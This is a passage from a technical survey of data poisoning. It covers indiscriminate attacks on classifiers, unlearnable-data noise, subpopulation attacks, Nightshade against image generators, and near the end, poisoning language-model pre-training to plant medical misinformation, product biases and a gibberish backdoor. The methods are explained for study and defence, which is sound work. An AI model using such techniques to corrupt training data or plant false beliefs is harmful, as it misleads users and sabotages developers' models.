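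*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* avoids both problems by treating training as a sequence of steps. In gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, each step moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The attacker can work backwards from the last step, calculating how the malicious example influenced each update and adding up the effects. Storing the parameters at every step would take too much memory, so the method reconstructs them by undoing each update. The method also works when training is incomplete, and the researchers used between 60 and 200 steps.

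They first tested the method on a spam dataset, with 100 training emails and up to 20 malicious ones. When malicious emails made up 15% of the training data, the error of two linear classifiers rose to as much as 30%, and the error of a neural network with ten hidden neurons reached 25%. On a ransomware dataset, the network seemed as vulnerable as the linear models.

Fewer than 6% poisoned examples nearly doubled the error of logistic regression trained on 1,000 images of all ten handwritten digits. Random label flips increased the error much less. The poisoning raised the error by a similar amount for most digits, but 5 was more vulnerable than the others.

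The method was much less effective against a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters. When the researchers added ten malicious images to 1,000 training images of the digits 1, 5 and 6, the network's error hardly changed. In the same test, the error of logistic regression rose from 2% to 4.3%, compared with 2.1% under random flips. The trial was small, with only three digits and 1% malicious data, and the researchers called for a more systematic one.

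### Why neural networks proved harder to degrade

Lu and colleagues ran a larger test on all ten digits and CIFAR-10, training the victim on 42,000 and 35,000 images respectively. The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean training set, or 2.9% of the combined set. The table shows the clean accuracy in per cent after each attack. "Total gradient" is their own method, and a dash means they didn't run the attack because it would have taken too long.

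| Model | No attack | Label flips | Back-gradient | Total gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 92.35 | 90.83 | 89.82 | 89.56 |
| Three-layer network, digits | 98.04 | 97.99 | 97.67 | 96.54 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 99.13 | 99.12 | 99.02 | 98.02 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 69.44 | 68.99 | – | 65.15 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95 | 94.79 | – | 89.41 |

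Label flips had almost no effect on the digit networks. When the researchers added as many flipped examples as clean ones, the two networks lost only 0.1 and 0.07 points. This is puzzling if they used the same rule as in the main experiment, which replaced each digit's label y with 10 − y. Images of a 3 would then be labeled 7 as often as 3, and nothing in the training data would indicate which label was right. Wrong labels scattered over the other nine digits would do less harm, since the right label would remain by far the most common.

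The older optimised attack, the back-gradient method, did little better on the networks, partly because it is slow. It produces poisoned examples one at a time. Against the convolutional network, it ran for 2,153 hours (about 90 days) and, by Lu and colleagues' measurement, lowered accuracy by 0.09 points.

The total gradient attack took 75 hours and lowered accuracy by 1.11 points. It trains a second neural network that turns clean images into poisoned ones, so the running time doesn't grow with the number of images. The attack alternates between updating this network once and updating a copy of the victim's model 20 times on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. To update the attacker's network, it uses the relationship with H⁻¹ from the previous attacks, but solves the equation approximately, without writing out the matrix. The poisoned images keep their original labels, and those made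 for the neural networks look much like ordinary training images.

Two variations show how much the attack depends on predicting the victim's response. In one, the researchers left out the victim's updates, so they optimised the attack against a model that never retrained. Logistic regression then lost 0.05 points of accuracy instead of 2.79. In the other, the attacker maximised the loss on the poisoned training set instead of the loss on clean validation images. This simplifies the mathematics, but an attacker can raise the training loss with images that are hard to fit, without affecting other predictions. The convolutional network's accuracy on digits rose from 99.13% to 99.55%.

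The digit networks lost less accuracy than logistic regression, but they also made fewer errors to begin with. The convolutional network's error rate on digits more than doubled, from 0.87% to 1.98%, while logistic regression's rose by about a third, from 7.65% to 10.44%. Lu and colleagues conclude that the networks are more robust, which is true in percentage points lost, but the convolutional network is less robust when measured by the relative increase in errors.

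Greater complexity doesn't always protect a network either. On CIFAR-10, the deeper ResNet-18 lost 5.54 points of accuracy, and the simpler convolutional network lost 4.29. Both losses exceed Kearns and Li's limit of 3% for this budget, while all the losses on digits in the table fall below it. Lu and colleagues found that larger budgets increased the damage only modestly. They had hoped for a method that would lower the victim's accuracy by many more points than the attacker's budget, as can happen with simpler models.

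They also assumed an attacker who knows the victim's training data, model and training procedure. When the attacker had to use a surrogate, the damage depended on which model served as the surrogate. Poison made for the convolutional network took 3.22 points from logistic regression, more than poison made for logistic regression did. Poison made for logistic regression took 0.27 points from the convolutional network. In the 2017 experiment, poison made for the convolutional network had hurt logistic regression no more than random flips did. But that poison had hardly affected the convolutional network either, so the experiment was a weak test of transfer.

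These results don't rule out a stronger attack on neural networks. The total gradient method took 162 hours on ResNet-18, with the work split over eight graphics processors, and Lu and colleagues considered larger datasets such as ImageNet still too computationally demanding. A weak result may therefore mean that the network is robust, or only that the attacker's search stopped too early. Khan and Abusager's 2026 experiments can't show which explanation is right, because they included no neural network and no optimised poison.

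### Harmful models that the attacker can't produce

To tell whether an attack fails because of a poor search or a real obstacle, one can ask which models an attacker could produce even with a perfect search. Some attackers first choose a harmful set of parameters and then look for poison that will make training arrive at it. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) examines when this is possible. ("Model-targeted" refers to the chosen parameters, not to particular inputs.) For any set of parameters, the paper derives a minimum ratio of poison to clean data that every successful attack must reach, along with a threshold that is easy to compute.

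Training ends where the slope of the loss is zero. At the attacker's chosen parameters, the clean examples usually produce a slope that would move the model away, so the poisoned examples have to cancel it exactly. If each poisoned example can add only a limited amount to the slope, the attacker needs a minimum number of them.

The example with six numbers shows how such a threshold arises. Suppose that inputs must lie between 0 and 10, and that the attacker wants to move the mean of class A from 2 to 6.5, which would make the classifier get 7 wrong. The three clean examples lie a total of 13.5 below 6.5. Each poisoned example can lie at most 3.5 above it, so the attacker needs at least 13.5/3.5, or about 3.9, which means four examples. No number of poisoned examples can move the mean to 11, because every input must be 10 or less.

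In the paper's experiments, an attack that cancels the slope in this way did more damage than earlier methods. The results confirmed that the threshold was accurate, although a sharper one may be possible. But the threshold only protects a model from ending up with one particular set of parameters. An attacker who can't produce that set may be able to produce another that is nearly as bad, and many attacks don't aim at particular parameters at all. The paper acknowledges this limitation, and also that most attacks, including its own, are designed for an attacker who knows a lot about the victim.

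### Why some datasets resist better than others

The threshold depends on the data as well as the model. If class B consisted of 5, 6 and 7 instead of 7, 8 and 9, the attacker would need only two points at 10, rather than four, to make the classifier misclassify the lowest member of class B. The classes would be closer together but the permitted range would be the same, so each poisoned example could have a larger effect relative to the gap between the classes.

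Experiments on real images offer only indirect evidence that well-separated classes resist poisoning better. Lu and colleagues found digits harder to poison than CIFAR-10, and suggest that the success of indiscriminate attacks may depend on the dataset. The unpoisoned convolutional networks reached 99.13% accuracy on digits and 69.44% on CIFAR-10, which is consistent with the digit classes being better separated. But the two experiments also used different victim networks and different networks to generate the poison, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

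## Making a whole dataset useless for training

Adding bad examples equal to 3% of the training set lowers a neural network's accuracy by a few percentage points. Someone who can slightly alter every training image can make the network little more accurate than guessing. Researchers call a dataset altered this way unlearnable data. The labels stay correct, and each change is too small to see. In most experiments, no colour value changes by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

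The person who alters the data is often its owner. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) considers someone who posts selfies and doesn't want a company to train a face recognition system on them. Huang and colleagues therefore call the owner a "defender", although the technique is data poisoning and other researchers use the term "poisoner". The owner can alter the photographs once, before uploading them, and has no control over the training or over images from other sources. People must still be able to share, inspect and otherwise use the data normally (*A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, 2025).

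### Noise that lowers the loss and noise that raises it

The literature calls the small changes noise, although they are usually far from random. Let δ be the noise added to an image x with the label y. The owner faces a bilevel problem:

> choose δ to maximise the trained model's loss on clean test images
>
> where training minimises the loss on the altered images x + δ with their correct labels y

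Two simpler constructions avoid having to solve this exactly.

Huang and colleagues use error-minimising noise, which makes the training images as easy as possible:

> min over θ of [ min over δ of the average L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with every entry of δ between −8/255 and 8/255

Here f is the model, θ its parameters and L the training loss. Training changes a model according to the slope of the loss. An example whose loss is already near zero has almost no slope, so the model learns almost nothing from it. To make the noise, the owner trains a surrogate model for a few steps, adjusts the noise on each image to lower the loss further, and repeats until the model makes hardly any errors on the altered images. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 network from 94.77% to 19.93%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Using one noise pattern for each class, instead of one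 for each image, reduced it to 16.42%.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, do the opposite. They train a model on clean images, freeze its parameters at θ\*, and look for error-maximising noise:

> max over δ of the sum of L(f(x + δ; θ\*), y)

This is how an evasion attacker makes a trained model misread an image, but here the altered images become training data. A second version pushes each image towards a wrong class g(y), for example from dog to cat, while the label remains "dog":

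> min over δ of the sum of L(f(x + δ; θ\*), g(y))

The first version lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.56% to 6.25%. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the first version lowered accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, and the second lowered it to 1.45%.

An accuracy of 6.25% is worse than guessing, so the network must have learned something systematically wrong. Fowl and colleagues explain that a dog photograph altered to be classified as "cat" contains faint features that networks use to recognise cats. A network trained on such images learns to associate those features with the label "dog", and later classifies clean photographs of cats as dogs. To test this, they gave each altered image the label that the frozen model assigned to it, and training on the same images then produced an accuracy of 75.69%.

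Huang and colleagues had found error-maximising noise ineffective when each image received its own pattern. They adjusted the noise 20 times per image, while Fowl and colleagues adjusted it 250 times. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), Liu, Chen and Zhang attribute the different results to the number of adjustments. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) reports that this noise also does less damage when the victim makes fewer passes through the data during training.

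### The noise as a shortcut

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for something the kinds of noise have in common, because two opposite objectives produce much the same result. They separated the noise from the images, gave each piece of noise its image's label, and trained a linear model on the noise alone. The model fitted between 91.5% and 100% of the labels, depending on the method that produced the noise, compared with only 49.9% when trained on the clean images.

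Tiny changes can be easy for a model to detect because they add up. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a linear model adds half of them and subtracts the other half, in a scrambled but fixed pattern. On an ordinary photograph, the additions and subtractions largely cancel. If noise raises every added number by 8/255 and lowers every subtracted number by 8/255, the total increases by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. A network can therefore use the noise as a shortcut, a simple cue that predicts the training labels but is absent from clean test images.

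Yu and colleagues then made such shortcuts without looking at the photographs. For each class, they generated random patterns of square patches that were similar to one another but distinct from those of other classes, and added them faintly to the images. Accuracy on clean test images fell from 94.69% to 13.54%. Generating the noise took less than three seconds, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise.

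Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether networks rely on the noise. They added noise from randomly chosen training images to clean test images and checked whether the network gave the label that belonged to the noise. It did so for 96.36% of the images with noise from their own method, which uses only a linear surrogate, but for only about 18% with one variant of error-minimising noise. So not every method creates a cue that works equally well on any image.

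The shortcut needn't be linear either. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues examined autoregressive noise, in which each pixel's change depends on those of its neighbours, in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023). A linear model fitted only 39.58% of the noise's labels, a smaller share than for clean photographs. Yet in the test by Liu and colleagues, networks trained with this noise followed it 99.52% of the time.

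A network trained on altered images can also learn the content as well as the shortcut. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues kept the feature extractors of such networks and retrained only the final classifier, using 5,000 clean images. Accuracy reached 69.99% with error-maximising noise, but only 34.09% with error-minimising noise that used one pattern per class. A feature extractor with random parameters reached 35.97%. Low accuracy on clean images therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing useful from the protected data.

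### When some of the data stays clean

The main objection to unlearnable data is that the effect nearly vanishes if the trainer also has some clean images. Huang and colleagues altered different shares of CIFAR-10 and, for each share, trained one network on all the images and another on only the clean ones. The table shows each network's accuracy on clean test images, in per cent, when each altered image has its own noise.

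| Share of images altered | Trained on all images | Trained on clean images only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95 | 94.95 |
| 20% | 94.38 | 93.75 |
| 40% | 93.10 | 92.56 |
| 60% | 91.90 | 89.77 |
| 80% | 86.85 | 84.30 |
| 100% | 19.93 | – |

An owner who wants to ruin the model fails as soon as a fifth of the data is clean, but one who only wants to keep their own images from being useful largely succeeds, because adding 40,000 altered images to 10,000 clean ones improved accuracy by just 2.55 points. Fowl and colleagues found a similar pattern with error-maximising noise. When half of the images were clean, adding the altered half lowered accuracy from 92.48% to 92.20%.

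Liu and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Let α be the altered share of the data, L_c the loss on the clean images, L_u the loss on the altered ones and η the size of a training step. To a close approximation, one step changes the clean loss by

> −η ∇L_c · [α∇L_u + (1 − α)∇L_c]

where ∇ denotes the slope with respect to the parameters. If the two slopes are perpendicular, their product is zero and the change is −η(1 − α)‖∇L_c‖². With 80% of the data altered, each step lowers the clean loss a fifth as much as it would without the altered images, but still lowers it. The altered images slow the learning without reversing it. Liu and colleagues assume that the slopes are perpendicular and support this with measurements, so the argument doesn't rule out noise designed to break the assumption.

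Protection works much better if the noise covers every example of one class. When Yu and colleagues applied error-minimising noise to a single CIFAR-10 class, the network got 2.4% of that class right and 94.6% of the others. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports the same pattern for a newer method. This selective damage resembles a subpopulation attack. So does Nightshade, a tool for artists that interferes with what image generators learn about chosen concepts.

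This matters for face recognition, where each person is a class. Huang and colleagues altered the photographs of 50 people in a dataset of 10,575 people. The trained system recognised those 50 in 16% of clean photographs and everyone else in 86%. But a system that compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person still performed well on the 50, because it had learned to describe faces from the other 10,525 people. The recognition result also depends on the trainer having no unaltered photographs of those 50, which is hard for a person to ensure if friends post pictures of them too.

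### An attempt to make partial noise work

Zhe and Sakuma consider an owner whose altered images are mixed with clean images from an unknown source in a training set. They tested seven existing methods on CIFAR-10, allowing most of them changes of up to 25/255, about three times the usual limit. The networks' accuracy ranged from 8.2% to 21.8% when every image was altered and from 86.4% to 93.8% when 80% were altered, compared with 94.1% for clean data.

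Zhe and Sakuma suspect a conflict in the bilevel problem. The owner wants a high loss on clean images, but the trainer's data now include clean images of the same kind, and training lowers the loss on them. Their alternative, the Parameter Matching Attack, gives the noise a different objective. The owner trains two models side by side:

1. One learns from clean images and from the owner's images with random wrong labels. This "destination model" is meant to perform badly.
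2. The other learns from the same clean images and from the owner's altered images with their correct labels.
3. After each training step, the owner adjusts the noise to bring the second model's parameters closer to those of the destination model.

The method aims to make correctly labelled images affect training in the same way as wrongly labelled ones. The owner doesn't have the trainer's clean images, so they use similar ones instead. The method divides the squared distance between the two models' parameters by the squared length of the destination model's last step, which keeps the measure useful late in training, when the steps become small.

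With changes of up to 25/255, about a tenth of the full brightness range, altering 20% of the images left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 88.4%. Altering 40% reduced it to 72.0%, and altering 80% reduced it to 60.2%. Huang and colleagues' network had reached 92.56% when trained on the clean 60% alone, so the altered 40% did harm beyond the loss of clean data. At the usual limit of 8/255, accuracy was still 90.9% with 80% of the images altered.

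A trainer who knows about the method can also train a separate model on each source of data and see which model performs badly. In Zhe and Sakuma's test, this identified the altered source every time. They argue that the trainer will then discard the data, which is what the owner wanted.

### Removing or ignoring the noise

Simple image processing can defeat some methods. In Liu and colleagues' tests, converting the images to greyscale raised accuracy under error-minimising noise from 24.82% to 89.15%, about the same as for clean greyscale images. Error-maximising noise remained effective after the conversion, with accuracy at 19.38%, but heavy JPEG compression raised accuracy to 83.14%, compared with 83.90% for equally compressed clean images.

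Another countermeasure is adversarial training, in which the trainer keeps making small changes to each image that make it as hard as possible to classify, so that the network learns to ignore them. It restored accuracy to 83.01% for a network trained on images with Fowl and colleagues' noise. But it takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy even when the training data is clean. One ImageNet network fell from 76.13% to 47.91%. To withstand adversarial training, *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduced noise that minimises the adversarial training loss. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues then found that different training settings let a network learn from those images too.

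They also proposed orthogonal projection, which needs less computation. The trainer fits a linear classifier to the altered images, then removes from every image the directions the classifier uses to predict the labels. This works well against linear patterns shared by a whole class. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) changes the training process instead. Networks learn both the content and the noise at first, but their early layers then come to depend on the noise. Training in stages prevents this and, according to the paper, defeated all the leading poisoning methods of the time.

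A trainer who starts from a pretrained network may not need a special countermeasure. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, which is closer to common practice than training from scratch. Under error-minimising noise with one pattern per class, it reached 61.82% accuracy, whereas a network trained from scratch reached 16.42%. Under one of the other methods it reached 82.72%, close to the 84.10% it reached with clean images. The pretrained network already recognises useful features, so it relies less on the shortcut. More advanced pretrained networks were even less affected by the noise.

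Li and colleagues propose noise designed to override an image's content. They adjust each class's noise pattern until a pretrained model assigns images of other classes to that class. The noise reduced the fine-tuned network's accuracy to 14.40%, but the heaviest JPEG compression raised it to 68.08%, compared with 73.95% for clean images. They note that such compression visibly degrades the images, though someone training a model may care only about accuracy.

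Owners can't update images that others have already downloaded, so the noise has to withstand future methods as well as current ones, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note. Some researchers have begun to look for guarantees instead of relying only on tests. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes one approach that derives certified upper limits on the accuracy that models can reach. Liu and colleagues set a more modest goal. They expect that models will always have some way to learn from the images, because the images must still look normal to people, and they consider the noise a practical success if that learning takes a lot of resources.

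## Damaging predictions about one group or subject

When unlearnable noise covers every training photograph of one class, a network fails on that class but still recognises the others. A subpopulation attack can be just as selective by adding examples instead of altering existing ones. It can also target groups that aren't classes, such as a demographic group in census records or an unnamed cluster of similar photographs.

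### Choosing a group and mislabelling its members

Jagielski and colleagues assume an attacker who can only add examples. The attacker doesn't know the victim's training data or parameters, but has separate data of the same kind. The attack has three steps:

1. Find a group. With a method called FeatureMatch, the attacker picks every example that shares certain annotations, such as race, gender and level of education. ClusterMatch needs no annotations. The attacker trains a surrogate model, records the numbers that one of its layers computes for each example, and sorts the examples into clusters with similar numbers, usually 100 of them.
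2. Take examples of that group from the attacker's own data and give them all the same wrong label, the one that produces the highest loss.
3. Add them to the victim's training set.

Mislabeling training examples from only one group damages the model's predictions for that group and confines the damage to it. If the model can separate the group from everything else, it can learn a wrong rule for the group and keep the right rule for the rest.

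The researchers tested ClusterMatch on CIFAR-10 photographs, faces (to predict gender), film reviews (positive or negative) and census records (income above or below $50,000). The table shows averages for the five worst-damaged groups in each test, when the attacker added about as many mislabelled examples as each group had members. Accuracy is in per cent and damage in percentage points.

| Data and model | Examples added | Clean accuracy | Damage to the group | Damage to everyone else |
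|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, small network | 121 | 80.3 | 32.7 | 1.4 |
| Photographs, large network | 181 | 86.3 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| Faces, only last layer trained | 48 | 84.6 | 13.2 | 0.3 |
| Faces, whole network trained | 38 | 96.3 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| Reviews, only last layers trained | 171 | 88.9 | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| Reviews, whole network trained | 136 | 91.3 | 12.9 | 0.5 |
| Census records, small network | 45 | 83.7 | 34.3 | 1.4 |

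The 181 photographs equal 0.7% of the 25,000 clean training images. In the worst single case, 126 mislabelled photographs lowered accuracy on one group by 74 points.

These groups ranked worst by damage on the test set, so an attacker who picks a group in advance should expect to do less damage. Some of the groups are very small. In the face data, FeatureMatch did the most harm to Latino and Middle Eastern people in one age band, for whom the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 60%. The loss was exactly 40 points at all three budgets the researchers tried, which suggests that the test set contained only a handful of these people.

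Low collateral damage can also be misleading, because even a small loss of accuracy outside the target group can mean many errors when most inputs are outside it. If the groups in the second row make up 0.7% of a test set of 10,000 photographs, each has about 72 members, and a loss of 61.6 points means about 44 extra errors. A loss of 1.3 points among the other 9,928 photographs means about 129. Members of the group are far more likely to be affected by the attack, but most of the new errors may still fall outside the group. Some of them may be due to chance, since retraining a network changes a few of its predictions even without an attack.

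Groups defined by categories that matter to people are harder to attack than groups defined by the model's representation of the data. On census records, with twice as many mislabelled examples as group members, FeatureMatch lowered accuracy in the five worst-hit groups by an average of 19.5 points and ClusterMatch by 36.7. Accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. On photographs, the average drop for the five worst-hit groups was 18.7 points when clusters were based on raw pixels and 32.7 when they were based on the small network's last layer. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture loses much of this advantage. When the clusters came from a different network, damage to the five worst-hit groups in the large network fell from 61.6 points to 15.7.

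Better poison can make up for a poorly chosen group, at least in simple models. In attacks on ten groups of faces where the victim trained only the last layer, plain label flipping caused an average of 8.4 points of damage. Adjusting the images with the H⁻¹ calculation used in indiscriminate attacks raised this to 38.6 points, but took an average of 5.4 hours per attack. A shortcut that leaves out H took 40 seconds and caused 15.5 points of damage. When the victim trained the whole network, the shortcut did less damage than plain label flipping, and the full calculation was too slow to finish.

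Mislabelled examples can also cause a defence to discard genuine data. One standard defence, TRIM, repeatedly trains the model and discards the examples with the highest loss. Jagielski and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which 30 poisoned examples outnumbered the 20 genuine ones in a group. The model learned the wrong label for the group, so the genuine examples had high losses and TRIM discarded them. On face images, TRIM eliminated the damage to one group (from 48 points to −2) but increased the damage to another (from 24 to 26).

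### Why some groups are easier to attack

Suppose a group has 40 training examples, all correctly labeled. If a learner gives each group its most common label, an attacker can make it get the whole group wrong by flipping 21 of those labels or adding 41 examples with the wrong label. The disputed newsletter in Kearns and Li's proof is a group of this kind.

Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, measure how closely a learner fits this description with a number δ, which limits how far the prediction for any one example can differ from the predictions for its group as a whole. At δ = 0 the learner decides group by group, and flipping just over half of a group's labels is enough to change its predictions for that group. Jagielski and colleagues prove a related result for attackers who add examples. If the data consist of k separate groups, adding poison equal to at most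 1/k of the dataset (1% for 100 groups) is more likely than not to change such a learner's model.

Real networks only partly behave like this. In the experiments above, no group's accuracy fell to zero, even when mislabelled examples outnumbered its members two to one. But larger models seem to come closer. Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 attacks on image and text classifiers and found that models with more parameters were significantly more vulnerable. Their explanation is that many groups are so rare that a model can get them right only by memorising a few examples, and a model with room to memorise rare correct labels can memorise wrong ones too. The table above shows the same trend, although its large and small models also differ in design or in how much of the network the victim trains.

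Some groups are harder to attack than others in the same model, which the number of parameters can't explain. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) studies these differences in linear support vector machines. It uses an attack that steers training towards a chosen model, here one that misclassifies the group. It defines a group's difficulty as the smallest amount of poison, as a share of the clean training set, that this attack needed to make the model misclassify at least half of the group.

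They tested four possible explanations for how difficult a group is to attack, using 12,317 groups in artificial datasets. Difficulty had no strong correlation with the group's size, the clean model's accuracy on the group, or its loss on the group. It correlated strongly with the difference in loss, on the clean data, between the clean model and the best harmful model they had found. An attack needs little poison if a model can get the group wrong and still fit the rest of the data.

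The six numbers from the earlier sections show why some targets are harder to attack than others. A classifier with a single boundary can get 7 wrong and the other five right, but it can't get 9 wrong without also getting 7 and 8 wrong. During training, the correct labels of 7 and 8 pull the boundary back. In the artificial datasets, attacking one group took twice as much poison as attacking another of similar size, even though both lay about equally far from the boundary and the clean model classified both perfectly.

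Part of this correlation is built into the attack, which steers training towards the same harmful models that the researchers use to measure the difference in loss. The choice of target model greatly affects how many poisoned examples the attack needs. For one group, it needed 87 when it aimed at a model that fitted the clean data well, and 647 when it aimed at one that fitted less well.

The amount of poison an attack needs also depends on how well the classes are separated. Among the groups that Rose and colleagues show from one poorly separated dataset, the hardest to attack required poison equal to 3.5% of the clean data. In a well-separated dataset, groups required from just over 5% to just under 36%. A model that is accurate overall can therefore still be vulnerable on some groups, and its accuracy doesn't show which ones.

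A group's description is a poor guide to how hard the group is to attack. Using census records, Rose and colleagues attacked 2,736 groups of people with incomes of $50,000 or less. Among groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, an attack was easier when more people with the same traits earned above $50,000, since those people's genuine records already support the wrong answer. But difficulty varied widely even among groups with similar shares of high earners. The attack needed poison equal to 7% of the training set (about 1,100 records) for female clerical workers listed as "Not In Family", but only 2% (about 310 records) for those listed as "Unmarried".

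The finding about size may not carry over to large networks. If a model learns each group's predictions separately, an attacker needs more poison for a larger group, because there are more correct labels to outweigh. A linear classifier uses one boundary for all groups, so a group's position can matter more than its size. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well their results extend to more complex models.

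### Teaching an image generator the wrong concept

A text-to-image model learns from captioned pictures and draws what a user describes in a prompt. It has no classes, but an attacker can pick a subject, such as dogs, and try to make the model draw something else whenever a prompt mentions it.

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nightshade* that an attack on one subject is feasible because each subject makes up a tiny part of the training data, so the attacker has to outweigh only the images related to that subject. In a collection of 600 million captioned images, "dog" appears in about 0.1% of the captions, and more than 92% of the nouns each appear in less than 0.04%.

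They began with plainly mismatched pairs, such as pictures of cats with captions about dogs. They trained a model from scratch on a million images, including an average of 2,260 related to each of the 121 subjects they attacked. Adding 500 mismatched pairs made the model draw the subject wrongly in 82% of cases, according to human raters, and 1,000 pairs raised this to 98%. But anyone who compares the pictures with the captions can spot such poison.

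Nightshade hides the mismatch. To turn dogs into cats, the attacker selects captions that focus on dogs, along with the photographs that belong to them. The attacker also has an existing generator draw typical cats. Each dog photograph x is then paired with one of these cat pictures, x_cat, and the attacker looks for a small change δ:

> choose δ to minimise ‖F(x + δ) − F(x_cat)‖² + c · max(visibility of δ − p, 0)

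F is the generator's feature extractor. The first term moves the altered dog image's features closer to those of a cat. The second penalises changes whose visibility to people exceeds a limit p, and c sets the size of the penalty. A person still sees a dog with a caption about a dog, so this is a clean-label attack. Because the cats are prototypical, the poison images have consistent effects on training, whereas genuine dog photographs differ so much that their effects partly cancel out.

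An attack counted as successful when an automatic classifier assigned the generated picture to a subject other than the one in the prompt. On four models, the success rate was about 70–80% with 50 altered images and more than 84% with 200. Clean models produced such mismatches less than 8% of the time. For the model trained from scratch, the number of altered images needed grew in proportion to the number of clean images related to the subject, and averaged 2% of that number.

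Three of the four models had been trained on hundreds of millions of images, and the researchers updated them with only 100,000 new ones. If "dog" is as common in the new captions as in the large collection, about 100 of them mention dogs, roughly as many as the attacker adds. A developer who updates a model with far more data would probably dilute the attacker's 100 images. But a successful attack fades slowly. A model poisoned with 500 images still failed 84% of the time after further training on 200,000 clean ones.

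The damage also spreads. The generator's text encoder turns words into lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings lie close together. Shan and colleagues measured success rates, in per cent, for other concepts at increasing distances from the poisoned one:

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Number of concepts (average) | With 100 altered images | With 300 altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
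| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85 | 97 |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76 | 96 |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69 | 88 |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22 | 55 |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5 | 6 |

Poisoning "dog" also spoils "puppy" and "husky", so users can't avoid the damage by rephrasing their prompts. Poisoning "fantasy art" affects pictures in the style of the fantasy painter Michael Whelan, but not Van Gogh's. This spread is an advantage for an artist who wants to deter unauthorised training, but in the terms used for classifiers it is collateral damage, and it grows as the attacker poisons more data.

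Poisoning enough subjects makes the attack indiscriminate. When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts with 100 images each, the model's pictures got worse even for prompts unrelated to any of them. FID, a standard measure of image quality on which lower is better, rose from 15.0 to 39.6, and a score of 49.4 corresponds to random noise. If this test used the same 100,000 clean images as the others, the 25,000 poisoned images made up a fifth of the training data, so the result is weak evidence that small attacks can add up to general failure in a large dataset.

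As with unlearnable data, a trainer may be able to remove the alteration. Shan and colleagues tested replacing every caption with one written by another model. This lowered the success rate by less than 6 points, because the captioning model also identified dogs in the altered photographs. Replacing captions leaves the pixels unchanged, so the result doesn't show how Nightshade would fare against the kind of image processing that defeated some unlearnable noise. The researchers also concede that a trainer might detect the altered images with a purpose-built filter.

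### Planting false claims in a language model

Language models first learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, a stage called pre-training. An attacker who publishes enough false text about a subject may be able to change what the model later writes about it.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of training text, by replacing some of the text with articles containing medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens made the trained models more likely to produce harmful medical statements. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a later discussion of AI in medicine, notes that the corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks. A developer who relied on exam questions would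 therefore miss the problem.

An older commercial chatbot wrote 50,000 false articles, averaging 600 tokens each, for less than $100. The smaller models in the study, with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 31.4 billion tokens, so 0.001% would be about 314,000 tokens, or some 520 articles. Alber and colleagues used 0.5% or 1% of the tokens in their larger attacks, which is 500 or 1,000 times the share.

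An attacker would also have to get the articles into the collection. Most of the medical content in The Pile comes from PubMed, whose research papers have passed peer review. Alber and colleagues classed such sources as stable, and classed open web pages, forums and user-written subtitles as vulnerable. They found that web pages still supply a significant part of the medical content. Their experiment starts with the false articles already in the training data, so it measures the harm such text can do, not the chance that an attacker could place it there.

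To measure the harm, the researchers prompted the models with openings such as a medical term followed by "treatment" or "risks", choosing at random among synonyms for the term, and reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages by hand. This tests whether the misinformation affects what a model writes about the subject as a whole, not just one memorised sentence.

*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* achieves a similar result through model poisoning rather than data poisoning. The study altered 1.1% of a trained model's parameters to plant false biomedical facts, and tested 1,025 such facts. The model's performance on other biomedical tasks stayed the same.

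An attacker might also want to shift a preference instead of a fact. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) calls this belief manipulation. The attacker picks two things that users might compare, such as two products, and poisons the pre-training text in favour of one. The poisoned models favoured that choice more often in both product and factual comparisons, including on prompts held back for testing. The bias survived alignment, the later training that makes a model follow instructions and behave acceptably. A separate attack in the paper, a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish, worked with 0.001% of tokens poisoned.

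Developers often continue pre-training an existing model on new text instead of starting again. *Layer of Truth* (2025) studies whether repeated false claims in the new text can overwrite facts the model has already learned. It tracks the model's internal representations of those facts during training, because the model's answers alone may not reveal whether the underlying knowledge has changed. The paper suggests that training to predict the next token may amplify frequently repeated claims, much as people tend to believe statements they have heard many times.

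### Where a group begins and ends

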